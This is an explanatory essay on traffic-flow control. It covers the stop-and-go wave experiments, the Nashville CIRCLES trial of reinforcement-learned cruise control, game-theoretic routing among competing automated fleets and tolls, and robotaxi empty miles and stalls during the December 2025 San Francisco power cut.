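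In Experiment A, the controlled car held a set speed unless it got too close to the car ahead. What counted as too close depended on how fast it was catching up. For example, if the set speed was 7.5 metres per second and the car ahead was doing 4.5, the controlled car kept to its set speed as long as the gap was at least 15 metres. It slowed gradually to 4.5 metres per second as the gap closed to 9.75 metres, and aimed for a complete stop at 7.5 metres. If the set speed matches the average speed of the traffic, the gap grows when the car ahead speeds up and shrinks when it slows down, and the controlled car rarely has to brake.

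In Experiment A, an observer chose the set speed. In Experiment B, a trained driver controlled the car without automation, aiming for the average speed of the previous lap. In Experiment C, the controller drove at the car's average speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap, and went up to 1 metre per second faster if the gap ahead grew too long. The table compares uncontrolled traffic with waves to the best period under control.

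| Measure, all cars | A: set speed | B: human driver | C: own average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Heavy braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Cars passing per hour | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

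Fuel use fell by 22% to 43% in the best periods from one run of each experiment. The results depended on the controlled car's speed. At 6.5 metres per second in Experiment A, the wave weakened but persisted. At 8 metres per second, the controlled car was faster than the traffic, so it had to brake repeatedly and the wave returned. The evidence that smoothing lets more cars through is weaker. Flow fell slightly in Experiment C, and the highest flow in Experiment A, 2,133 cars per hour, came after the researchers had switched the controller off.

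One car was enough because nobody could overtake on the single-lane ring, so over a few laps every car had to average the same speed as the controlled one. A wave travelling backwards also had to pass through that car, and if it didn't brake, the driver behind had no reason to brake either. The other drivers matched its steady speed by closing gaps, as the researchers had asked, so they didn't have to learn anything or give anything up.

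On a ring road, the controlled car also benefits from the smoother traffic it creates, because the cars behind it are also the cars in front. On an open road, the cars behind benefit, but the controlled car may never follow any of them.

### Room for others to cut in

A smoothing car needs space in front of it. If the car ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 15 metres per second and 20 seconds at 5, a car that holds a steady 10 falls 100 metres behind, then makes up the distance when the car ahead slows. On a motorway with several lanes, other cars can move into that space. The smoothing car then has to brake or drop back, and each car that moves in puts it one place further back. Lane changes can also trigger waves, so a long gap that attracts cars from the next lane may disturb the traffic there.

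*Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) extends the ring approach to open roads but assumes a single lane, leaving lane changing to later research. It suggests that drivers will be less likely to overtake a car whose controller takes their interests into account. This is plausible for drivers who notice the smoother ride, but others may see only an empty space to move into.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

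The largest test on an open road was on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, from 14 to 18 November 2022. The CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities working with carmakers, put 100 controlled cars into the morning rush hour. People steered, and the control system set only speed and following distance. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the control system's two layers.

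A central speed planner combined an outside company's traffic data, which were about three minutes old, with reports that the controlled cars sent every second. About once a minute, it set each lane's target speed to the average speed over a stretch of road ahead. If the first half of that stretch was moving at 60 mph and the second half at 20, the target was 40, so a car began to slow before it reached the queue. The planner also added a slow zone ahead of a fixed bottleneck.

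In 97 of the cars, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning then chose the settings of the ordinary cruise control. A computer in the car applied them by electronically pressing the steering-wheel buttons. The reward at each step of training was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − c₃Ē − c₄G

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed and v* the planner's target. Ē is the average fuel consumption of a number of vehicles, and G is 1 if the gap is too short or too long and 0 otherwise. The weights c₁ to c₄ set how much each penalty counts. Because Ē is an average over several vehicles, the network had a reason to save fuel for others as well.

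Lee and colleagues also limited how far the car could depart from the surrounding traffic, partly for what they call "social acceptability". Its speed setting could be at most 15 mph below or 5 mph above its recent average speed. *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California*, a research note from the state's transport department, Caltrans, likewise says good controllers balance following the planner's target with not falling too far behind.

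*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) calls the training methods single-agent algorithms. Such algorithms suit this problem better than they suit most of the earlier games, because the controlled car needs other drivers to follow it, not to cooperate with it. Differences between cars still make the problem difficult. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) trains a controller for one car in a simulated line of human drivers while varying features such as the car's weight, engine response and tyre grip.

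### What the test could show

The clearest published result comes from a single car, a Toyota RAV4 that ran a controller built from explicit formulas instead of a neural network. On 16 November, cameras along the motorway recorded every vehicle around it, and Hayat and colleagues compared the cars behind it with those up to 1,400 metres ahead in the same lane.

| Stretch behind the car | 200 m | 400 m | 600 m | 800 m | 1,000 m | 1,200 m | 1,400 m |
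|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in speed variance | −58% | −52% | −52% | −41% | −22% | −11% | +5% |

The waves began to return about 600 metres behind the car. In a lane without a controlled car, they continued through the whole stretch, which supports the claim that the car caused the difference. But the figures come from one wave on one morning. The effect was also smaller than in the ring experiments, which reduced the variance of speed (the square of its standard deviation) by 75% to 96%.

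Hayat and colleagues expected controlled cars to make up 1% to 3% of the traffic, which may have been too few to keep a whole lane smooth. Each lane would need a controlled car every 600 metres, which is one car in 24, or about 4%, if a congested lane holds 40 cars per kilometre. At 1% to 3%, the controlled cars in a lane would be 0.8 to 2.5 kilometres apart, and waves could form again between them. Cars cutting in also interrupted control, because a close cut-in could switch the system off, and the driver then had to restore the gap before switching it on again.

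Claims about the whole fleet are harder to check because nobody can rerun the same rush hour without the 100 controlled cars. According to *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025), the Berkeley researchers reported smoother flow, less congestion and lower energy use for all drivers. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley team, gives energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars, not across the whole motorway.

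The Nashville energy figures also depend on calculation. On the ring, a device in each car logged its fuel use, but in Nashville, as *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) explains, the researchers used models that estimate fuel use from a vehicle's movements. Lee and colleagues had also used such models in the training reward. If a model underestimates the fuel that a driving style uses, training will favour that style and the evaluation will overstate its savings. Tests with real vehicles on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that measures a car's output, help guard against this.

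Alexandre Bayen, a Berkeley engineer on the project, told Fortune that drivers would travel at the same average speed but use 10% less energy; shorter journeys were not the main aim. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) suggests that controlling speeds could also save time. It simulates 5.6 kilometres of the same motorway, using recordings from the two weeks after the test. On the eight congested days, speed control could have removed between 17% and 89% of the congestion, or 0.5 to 2 minutes per vehicle. These results come from a simulation, not a trial with controlled cars, and the wide range suggests that a smoothing system would be far more useful on some days than others.

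### Who pays and who saves

In Experiment B, a person smoothed traffic without any automation, so drivers could do it now if they wanted to. The owner of a smoothing car saves fuel and gets a gentler ride, but loses time whenever somebody cuts in. At 1,800 cars per hour in a lane, cars pass 2 seconds apart, so each car that cuts in delays the owner by about 2 seconds.

Suppose a commuter burns 2 litres of petrol in heavy traffic, at $1 a litre, and smoothing the traffic saves 15% of that fuel, or 30 cents. Suppose also that each car that cuts in delays the commuter by 2 seconds, which costs 1 cent if the commuter values time at $18 an hour. Smoothing is worthwhile for the commuter only if fewer than 30 cars cut in.

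The drivers behind an equipped car pay nothing for it. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) reports that one equipped car could influence up to 20 surrounding cars and that all vehicles benefit. If 20 drivers each save 20 cents, they save $4 in total, far more than the equipped car's owner gains or loses.

In the Nashville test, the smoothing was a beneficial externality, not a social dilemma, because the drivers behind had no smoothing mode and so could not cooperate in return. Even if every car had a smoothing mode, there would be no dilemma as long as the fuel each owner saved was worth more to them than the time they lost, because owners would use it for their own benefit.

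A dilemma could arise if the smoothing mode were common and cost its users more than it saved them. Suppose 21 commuters share a lane every morning, one smoothing car is enough for all of them, and its owner loses 20 cents while each of the others gains 20. If they take turns, each gains an average of 18.1 cents per trip, compared with nothing if nobody smooths. A commuter who skips every turn while the others take theirs gains 19.0 cents, and one who takes their turns when nobody else does loses 1.0. Both greed and fear are therefore present, but the temptation to skip is only about 1 cent per trip, so a small reward could remove it.

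A company with many cars on the road would recover part of the benefit, as the fleet did in the ten-car example. With 3% of the traffic, it would own on average 0.6 of the 20 cars behind, which would be worth another 12 cents to it. It could then tolerate 42 cut-ins instead of 30. A company with electric cars has less to gain, because they already recover some energy when they brake.

A carmaker can choose how its cruise control behaves. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that engineers can train automated cars to drive selfishly or "a little altruistically". But buyers may not pay extra for a system that mostly saves other people's fuel. Lee and colleagues observe that commercial systems focus on safety and comfort rather than road efficiency.

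So far, public money has paid for much of the work. The US Department of Energy budgeted $3.5 million over three years for CIRCLES, with a target of at least 10% energy savings. Tennessee's transport department helped fund *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), which grew out of further field experiments in autumn 2025. These grants support research and don't pay drivers to run a smoothing mode. In the example with 50 cut-ins, any payment between 20 cents and $4 per trip would leave both the owner and the drivers behind better off. The drivers behind can't easily tell which car helped them, so the payment would probably have to come from a road authority, perhaps as a toll discount.

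## Route choice when several companies direct traffic

The routes a company chooses for its cars also affect other people's journeys. If it sends all its cars down the quickest road, that road becomes slower for everyone on it.

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Two roads lead from a suburb to a city centre. The long road is wide and always takes 1 hour. The short road is narrow and takes x hours, where x is the share of the traffic that uses it. The short road never takes longer than the long one, so selfish drivers all choose it, and each takes 1 hour. If half of them took the long road, the short road would take half an hour, and the average would be ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 hours. No other split gives a lower average, so the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the selfish average to the best possible one, is 1/0.75, or about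 1.33.

This is a social dilemma if drivers can take turns. When they all alternate between the two roads, each averages 45 minutes, but a driver who takes the short road every day while the others alternate needs only 30. If nobody alternates, everyone takes 60 minutes, and a driver who starts alternating alone still takes 60. The incentive not to alternate therefore comes from greed (saving time when others alternate) and not from fear (of losing time by alternating alone).

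### Companies that route their own cars

Suppose that n companies each control 1/n of the cars, and that each minimises the total travel time of its own fleet. Let y be the share of all traffic that one company sends along the short road, and X the total share on that road. The company's travel time is then

(1/n − y) × 1 + y × X

Moving one more car to the short road saves that car 1 − X hours but slows down the company's other cars there, which together lose y. The company therefore stops moving cars when 1 − X = y. Every company does the same, so adding up their shares gives X = n(1 − X), or X = n/(n + 1). The average for all traffic is

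(1 − X) × 1 + X × X = 1 − X(1 − X) = 1 − n/(n + 1)²

| Equal fleets | Share of cars on the short road | Average time (hours) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.778 | 46.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.813 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.840 | 50.4 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.917 | 55.0 |
| Very many | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 60 |

A single company directing all the traffic achieves the lowest possible average travel time because all the delay its cars cause falls on its own passengers. With more companies, more of the delay each one causes falls on other companies' passengers.

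*When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) proves that this equilibrium is the only one and extends it to fleets of different sizes. A company whose share of the traffic is below 1 − X sends all its cars along the short road, and each larger company sends exactly 1 − X. For example, if three companies have 60%, 25% and 15% of the cars, the two smaller ones use only the short road, and the largest sends half of its cars each way. The largest company's passengers average 51 minutes, and the other companies' passengers take 42. As in the ten-car example, the largest fleet keeps some of its cars off the short road, and the other fleets gain more from this than it does.

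Two equal companies face a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows the average travel time, in minutes, for one company's passengers when each company either splits its cars evenly or follows the selfish plan of sending two-thirds of them along the short road.

| Company's plan | Rival splits evenly | Rival is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Split evenly | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| Selfish | 43.3 | 46.7 |

Only a few minutes per trip are at stake, but the companies face the same choice every morning. With these numbers, tit-for-tat makes an even split worthwhile if the chance of another such morning is at least 2/3. Two companies could therefore plausibly keep to the optimum, provided that their passengers accept the routes they get.

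### An altruistic fleet among selfish drivers

Now suppose one company controls 20% of the cars and selfish human drivers control the rest. The humans all use the short road as long as it takes less than an hour. If the company wants to minimise everybody's total travel time, it sends all its cars along the long road. The short road then takes 0.8 hours, and the average travel time is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 hours. A selfish company would send half of its cars each way, because each car it adds to the short road delays its other cars there.

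| Company's aim | Its passengers (minutes) | Everyone else (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company, all drivers selfish | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Minimise its own fleet's time | 57 | 54 | 54.6 |
| Minimise everyone's time | 60 | 48 | 50.4 |

The altruistic company's passengers are no worse off than if the company didn't exist. But each of them could save 12 minutes by driving alone, and those who stayed would still be tempted to leave, because the short road stays quicker until the last passenger has left the company. A company that sold only door-to-door transport would probably lose them. Even the selfish company has this problem, since its passengers take 3 minutes longer than everyone else.

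A lower fare might keep them. If passengers value their time at $18 an hour, 12 minutes is worth $3.60 per trip. For every 100 cars on the two roads, the company would have to give up $72 in fares, while the 80 drivers on the short road would gain $288 worth of time. That gain would more than cover the discount, but the company has no way to collect it from those drivers.

The company could also look for customers who are more willing to take a slower route. *Altruistic Autonomy* (2018), an earlier model of parallel roads, assumes that some users of automated cars will accept slower routes to varying degrees. Deliveries that aren't urgent could also take the long road.

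### When passengers can overrule the route

Geffner and colleagues consider passengers who stay with their company but can ignore its instructions. For example, the owner of an automated car might follow a planning service's route on most days and choose the short road by hand on others. The researchers ask whether companies can reach the 45-minute average if no group of vehicles gains in the long run by leaving its assigned route and no company gains by changing its plan.

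In their solution, each company sends half of its cars along each road and rotates them, so that every passenger averages 45 minutes. A passenger whose turn it is to take the long road could save 30 minutes by switching. The companies deter this as follows:

1. They watch for more traffic on the short road than their plans allow.
2. If they find it, each company goes back to the routing that is best for its own fleet. With four equal companies, the short road then takes 48 minutes, so even a passenger who uses it every day is at least 3 minutes worse off than under the rotation.
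3. They continue for N + 1 days, where N is the smallest whole number for which N(X − ¾) is more than ½. Over that time the losses add up to more than the half-hour saved. This takes 12 days with four equal companies and 5 days with ten.
4. They return to the even split. If more cars switch in the meantime, the extra days are added on.

The threat is credible because each company does what is best for its own fleet while it punishes. Geffner and colleagues rule out "collective punishments", in which a company makes things worse for every company, including itself. This is why a single company can't use the method. Crowding the short road to punish disobedient passengers would delay only its own customers.

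Two equal companies can't sustain the rotation by threatening punishment either. If they punish by routing selfishly, two-thirds of the traffic takes the short road, which then takes 40 minutes. A passenger who always took that road would still travel faster than under the 45-minute rotation. The threat barely works with three equal companies. In general, it works if every company has less than a quarter of the traffic and fails if one has more than half.

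The paper's claim that competition is necessary for the best outcome is compatible with the fleet formula, in which more companies make the average worse, because the two describe different situations. The formula covers a single day on which every car obeys its company, so one company is enough to reach 45 minutes. In the repeated game, passengers can disobey. The companies ordinarily cooperate, and the prospect of selfish competition between them deters passengers from disobeying.

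Whether a city needs several companies depends on how easily passengers can override a route. A robotaxi passenger can't take the wheel, so the one-day formula is more accurate for those cars. But a passenger who can switch to another service, or drive instead, can still avoid the assigned route.

The deterrent would be hard to use in practice. The companies detect disobedience from the extra traffic, and the effect of one car among thousands would be too small to distinguish from normal daily variation. The punishment also falls on obedient passengers. Geffner and colleagues offer a gentler version for companies that can identify the disobedient cars, which can then make amends by taking the long road for several days.

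Human drivers are a bigger difficulty. Geffner and colleagues treat human drivers' routes as fixed and count the congestion they cause as part of the road. If 60% of the traffic in Pigou's example were human drivers on the short road, the companies' best plan would be to send all their cars along the long road every day. Their passengers would take 60 minutes while the humans took 36, and no rotation among the companies' cars could make that fair. The proofs also cover only Pigou's two roads, although the researchers conjecture that similar limits apply to other networks.

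### Altruistic cars on larger networks

On Pigou's roads, an altruistic car can only help. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, examine whether this is true elsewhere. Their human drivers minimise their own travel time, and their automated cars minimise the total for everybody. If f is the traffic on a road and t(f) its travel time, a human driver counts the road as costing t(f). An altruistic car counts

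t(f) + f × t′(f)

where t′(f) is the extra time that a little more traffic adds for each car already there. On Pigou's short road this comes to x + x = 2x, so an altruistic car chooses the long road whenever more than half of the traffic is on the short one.

Yi and Wei show that altruistic cars never increase total travel time on parallel roads, or on sets of parallel roads joined end to end. Altruistic cars don't change total travel time if every route takes the same time when empty and congestion grows as the same power of traffic on each road, because they and human drivers then rank the routes identically.

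On some networks, a few altruistic cars increase total travel time. Yi and Wei give an example with two main routes, a connecting road between them and a direct road that takes 18.3 units of time when empty. Human drivers take about 13.9 units on the other routes. An altruistic car takes the direct road because, if nobody else changed route, this would save others more time than it adds to the car's own trip. But some human drivers then switch to a path that crosses the connecting road and uses the busiest part of both main routes, which cancels the benefit. Total travel time rises with the share of altruistic cars until they make up about 5% of the traffic.

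The rise in the example is only about 0.1%, so it is more a warning about small trials than a reason to avoid altruistic routing. Yi and Wei also prove that putting all the altruistic cars under one controller leads to the same equilibrium as letting each car choose its own route, provided that travel times rise at a steady or increasing rate with traffic. But their controller takes the human drivers' routes as given. A controller that anticipated the drivers' reaction could avoid the harm in this example by keeping its cars off the direct road.

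### Fleets among drivers who learn

Human drivers don't know every road's travel time, and they take days to notice a change. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 commuters who choose daily between two routes much like Pigou's. The short route takes 5 minutes when empty and the long one 15, but the short one has less capacity. Each driver has a fixed preference for one route. After each trip, the driver updates the expected time for the route taken, giving the new travel time a weight of 20%. After 200 days, a centrally controlled fleet replaces some of the drivers. Every morning it predicts exactly how many humans will take each route, then divides its own cars between the routes to suit its aim.

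A small selfish fleet sends all its cars along the short route, which benefits its passengers but leaves the remaining human drivers worse off. In Pigou's example, by contrast, a selfish fleet helped everyone else because human drivers had already filled the short road. Here, some human drivers stay on the long route because they prefer it, so the short route is quicker and has room for the fleet to fill. Jamróz and colleagues find that when human drivers' preferences are weak, a selfish fleet tends to benefit both its passengers and human drivers, with human drivers benefiting more, as in Pigou's example.

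A large selfish fleet has to spread its cars over both routes to avoid slowing them with its own congestion, and human drivers then gain more than the fleet's passengers do. In the study's preprint, *Social impact of CAVs* (2024), this change happens when the fleet makes up about 25% of the traffic.

The researchers also test a malicious fleet, which tries to maximise human drivers' travel time. This might make sense for a company that wanted to push others off part of the network and control it later. A small malicious fleet behaves much like a selfish one. A large one can make traffic swing back and forth between the routes, because it changes its plan overnight while the humans adapt slowly. Everyone's journeys then get longer, including those of the fleet's own passengers.

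No real company could predict human choices perfectly. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) also assumes perfect prediction, but describes this as hardly realistic, though reasonable where drivers take many days to react.

In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption and let the cars learn. They simulate 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small Hungarian town, and replace 377 of them with automated cars. Each automated car trains its own deep Q-network, and the human drivers later adapt to the automated cars. The table shows changes in average travel time.

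| Automated cars' aim | Automated cars | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Half own time, half everyone's average | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Everyone's average only | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Lengthen human drivers' trips | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

Some cars were rewarded only for lowering the mean travel time of all cars that set out within five minutes of their own, but they raised it instead. One car's choice of route barely changes that mean, so the cars probably couldn't learn which of their choices had helped, much like the idle players in Cleanup that shared their group's reward. The malicious cars did slow the human drivers down, but they added far more to their own travel time than to the humans'.

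Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, give each car a more informative reward:

r = −(own travel time) − β × (extra time it causes others)

They calculate the extra time by rerunning the day's traffic without that car and comparing everyone else's journey times. In a model of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 40% of the cars automated, selfish cars lengthened human trips by 1.7%. With β at 0.1, the increase was 1.1%, and the saving for all traffic rose from 0.5% to 0.9%.

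The automated cars' own saving also rose, from 3.74% to 3.79%, and Psarou and colleagues conclude that the cars benefit from acting socially. But the increase is tiny compared with the variation between their three runs. A higher β helped human drivers a little more but made the automated cars and the traffic as a whole worse off. This is surprising because β = 1 gives others' time the same weight as the car's own, which is Yi and Wei's definition of altruism. The larger social term may have made learning harder, or the human drivers and automated cars may have been sharing roads on which partial altruism does harm.

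When only some automated cars were social, their passengers fared worse than those in the selfish ones. Psarou and colleagues gave the social reward to the 10% of automated cars whose routes mattered most to total travel time. Those cars' trips became 0.2% longer than before automation, while the selfish automated cars' trips became 4.2% shorter. When a random 10% received the reward instead, the gap almost disappeared: the social cars' trips became 3.5% shorter and the selfish cars' trips 3.8% shorter. The large sacrifice may fall on a few cars in critical places, or those cars may have had less to gain to begin with. Either way, a company would find it easier to compensate a few passengers than a whole fleet.

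### Competing for passengers

Passengers cannot leave the fleet in any of these experiments. Jamróz and colleagues add a simple model in which people can switch between driving and joining the fleet. In it, malicious fleets and "disruptive" ones, which also consider their own travel times, may end with a larger share of the traffic than other fleets. The researchers warn that operators may come to prefer such strategies. Pigou's example suggests that these fleets gain passengers because people compare the fleet with driving, so a company can attract them by making driving worse, while an altruistic company loses them by making driving better. The researchers stress that little is known about how people would actually switch.

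Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting*, model the competition in more detail. Four ride-hailing companies run both automated and human-driven cars on a simplified version of the road network in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Travellers compare fares, travel times and waiting times, and can always drive themselves. Each company maximises profit, subject to a limit on how far its automated cars may stray from the quickest route while carrying a passenger.

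Profits from automated cars generally rose as the limit loosened. When only one company had this freedom, it earned far more than its rivals. Passengers switched to human-driven cars, and some gave up ride-hailing and drove themselves, but too few left to make the detours unprofitable. Fares for automated rides also rose as the limit loosened. In the model, fares include a charge for travel time, so some of the profit may come from billing passengers for longer trips.

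Hou and colleagues report that total driving time and distance generally fell as the limit loosened, which they attribute to better use of the network. Part of the fall could simply be because people who drive themselves don't need a car to come and collect them. The result is therefore weak evidence that a profit-seeking company's detours help other drivers. The model doesn't include companies that want to help.

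### Tolls

A road authority can change drivers' choices without controlling any of the cars. On Pigou's roads, a driver who joins the short road when half of the traffic is on it adds a total of half an hour to other people's trips. If the authority charges a toll worth half an hour, which is $9 for drivers who value their time at $18 an hour, the 30-minute trip plus the toll is equivalent to the hour that the long road takes. Traffic can then settle at an even split because nobody gains by switching, so the toll serves the same purpose as Geffner and colleagues' rotation and punishments. Economists call this a Pigouvian toll, or marginal-cost pricing.

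Drivers benefit from the toll only through its revenue, which averages $4.50 per driver. Those on the long road still take an hour, and those on the short road pay a toll equal to the value of the time they save. If the authority returns the revenue equally to everyone, or spends it on something worth as much to them, each driver ends up as well off as with a 45-minute trip and no toll.

The toll has to apply to everyone who uses the road. Yi and Wei note that marginal-cost pricing does not guarantee the best outcome if only some travellers respond to it. They cite an earlier proof that, when travellers differ in how they respond, any scheme that ignores the network's layout and improves traffic on some networks must worsen it on others. Charging only robotaxis would have a similar effect to the altruistic fleet, with their passengers taking the longer road and leaving the shorter one to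 everyone else.

Fleets also need a different toll from individual drivers, because a company already counts the delay to its own cars. With n equal fleets, the right charge on Pigou's short road covers only the delay to other companies' cars:

toll = ½ − 1/(2n) hours

The correct toll is zero for one company, the equivalent of 15 minutes for two, and close to 30 for very many. If the authority charged two companies the equivalent of 30 minutes, they would send only a third of their cars along the short road, and the average trip would take 46.7 minutes, the same as with no toll. To set the toll correctly, the authority would need to know how much of the road's traffic each company controls.

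## Robotaxi fleets and the use of city streets

A robotaxi takes up road space even when nobody is in it. It drives around between bookings, stops in traffic lanes to pick people up, and sometimes stalls until a remote worker helps. The operator bears only part of the delay this causes.

### Driving empty

Waymo must report its California mileage to the state agency that licenses its passenger service. Awad Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, analysed 86 million miles driven from August 2023 to December 2025 and found that the cars had a passenger on board for only 53.6% of that distance. Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the same filings, has figures up to June 2026. The table compares the second quarter of each year.

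| April to June | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total miles (millions) | 2.6 | 13.7 | 28.1 |
| Waiting for a booking or repositioning | 39% | 31% | 26% |
| Driving to a pick-up | 15% | 14% | 15% |
| Carrying a passenger | 46% | 55% | 59% |
| Empty miles (millions) | 1.4 | 6.2 | 11.6 |

The 2026 totals are minimums because some of the figures are confidential. The share of miles driven empty has fallen from 54% to 41% in two years, but the fleet has grown so fast that empty miles have increased to about eight times their earlier level. Zoox's cars were empty for 57% of their California miles in June 2026, down from 75% in January, according to Platform Aeronaut, but they drove only 76,000 miles that month.

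Human-driven ride-hailing cars are no better than robotaxis at avoiding empty miles. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that they drive more than 40% of their miles without a passenger. Streetsblog SF (2026) argues that a company managing a whole fleet should be able to route its cars to avoid much of this empty driving.

The effect of robotaxis on traffic depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. In the second quarter of 2026, the average Waymo ride in California covered 3.9 miles with a passenger and 2.7 without. If the ride replaced an Uber trip, it probably added little traffic. If it replaced a trip in the passenger's own car, it added 2.7 miles, less any distance the passenger would have driven looking for parking. If it replaced a bus trip, it added about 6.6 miles.

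Mileage is also a poor measure of delay, since an empty car delays almost no one at three in the morning. City staff rarely have the data to work out how robotaxis affect congestion, according to *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide from NACTO, the US association of city transport officials.

Robotaxis could also reduce congestion by crashing less often, because crashes block lanes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo claims 88% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) gives the company's figure for all its cities as 92%, but notes that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence about everyday delays, because serious crashes are rare.

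### Cruising or parking

At the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had about 18 minutes between trips and drove about 2.8 miles without a passenger per trip. They averaged only about 9 miles per hour in that time, so they were probably stationary for part of it. A company can choose how much of this time its cars spend cruising or parked.

Suppose two companies of equal size have cars waiting in a city centre, with invented numbers for earnings and costs. A waiting car earns an average of $10 an hour from the bookings it picks up. Keeping it in an off-street car park costs the company $3 an hour in rent and slower pick-ups. A cruising car causes delays that cost $20 an hour in total. Delayed cars complete fewer trips, so each company bears a part of this cost equal to its share of the traffic. The table shows what a company earns per waiting car per hour.

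| Each company's share of traffic | Both park (R) | Park alone (S) | Cruise alone (T) | Both cruise (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.00 | $5.00 | $8.00 | $6.00 |
| 2% | $7.00 | $6.60 | $9.60 | $9.20 |

If each company has 10% of the traffic, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns more by cruising, but both would earn more if both parked than if both cruised. Tit-for-tat makes parking worthwhile if the chance of another such hour is at least 1/2 and each company can tell what the other's waiting cars are doing.

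If each company bears 2% of the delay, both would rather keep cruising than both stop, so the condition R > P fails and there is no dilemma between them. Each cruising car causes $20 of delay an hour, of which $19.20 falls on other people. This is a one-sided externality, and the companies have no reason to agree to stop.

With these numbers, the game is a dilemma only if each company has between 7.5% and 15% of the traffic. A company with more than 15% parks its cars for its own benefit. Companies with unequal shares may not be in a dilemma either. If one has 10% and the other 2%, the larger one would gain from an agreement to park, but the smaller one would lose.

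Robotaxis are probably only a small share of traffic on most streets, so the second row is more realistic for now. The first row might apply outside a stadium after a match.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go, and it waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and that slow responses added to the congestion.

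Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the state regulator in January. The city gave its own account in February, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings give this sequence of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
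| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of incidents than at any other time that day |

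Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, although the county transport authority (SFCTA) describes these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

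The city identified 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stalled Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

It is unclear how much of the gridlock the robotaxis caused. Waymo says the main causes were the scale of the power cut and the number of dark signals. SFMTA accepts that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars and the power cut, but says the city's count is too low because staff had more urgent things to do than file reports. Details of where and for how long each car stopped would help settle this, but Waymo treats them as confidential.

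Waymo's explanation may also be incomplete, because one of its cars was in the firefighters' way at the substation nearly three hours before the surge in requests.

### Waiting for a remote worker

A few days after the power cut, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested three possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: the cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected the remote workers' advice, or Waymo might have had a poor system for handling more requests than its staff could answer. Waymo confirmed in its account that requests piled up, but didn't explain how it decided which to answer first.

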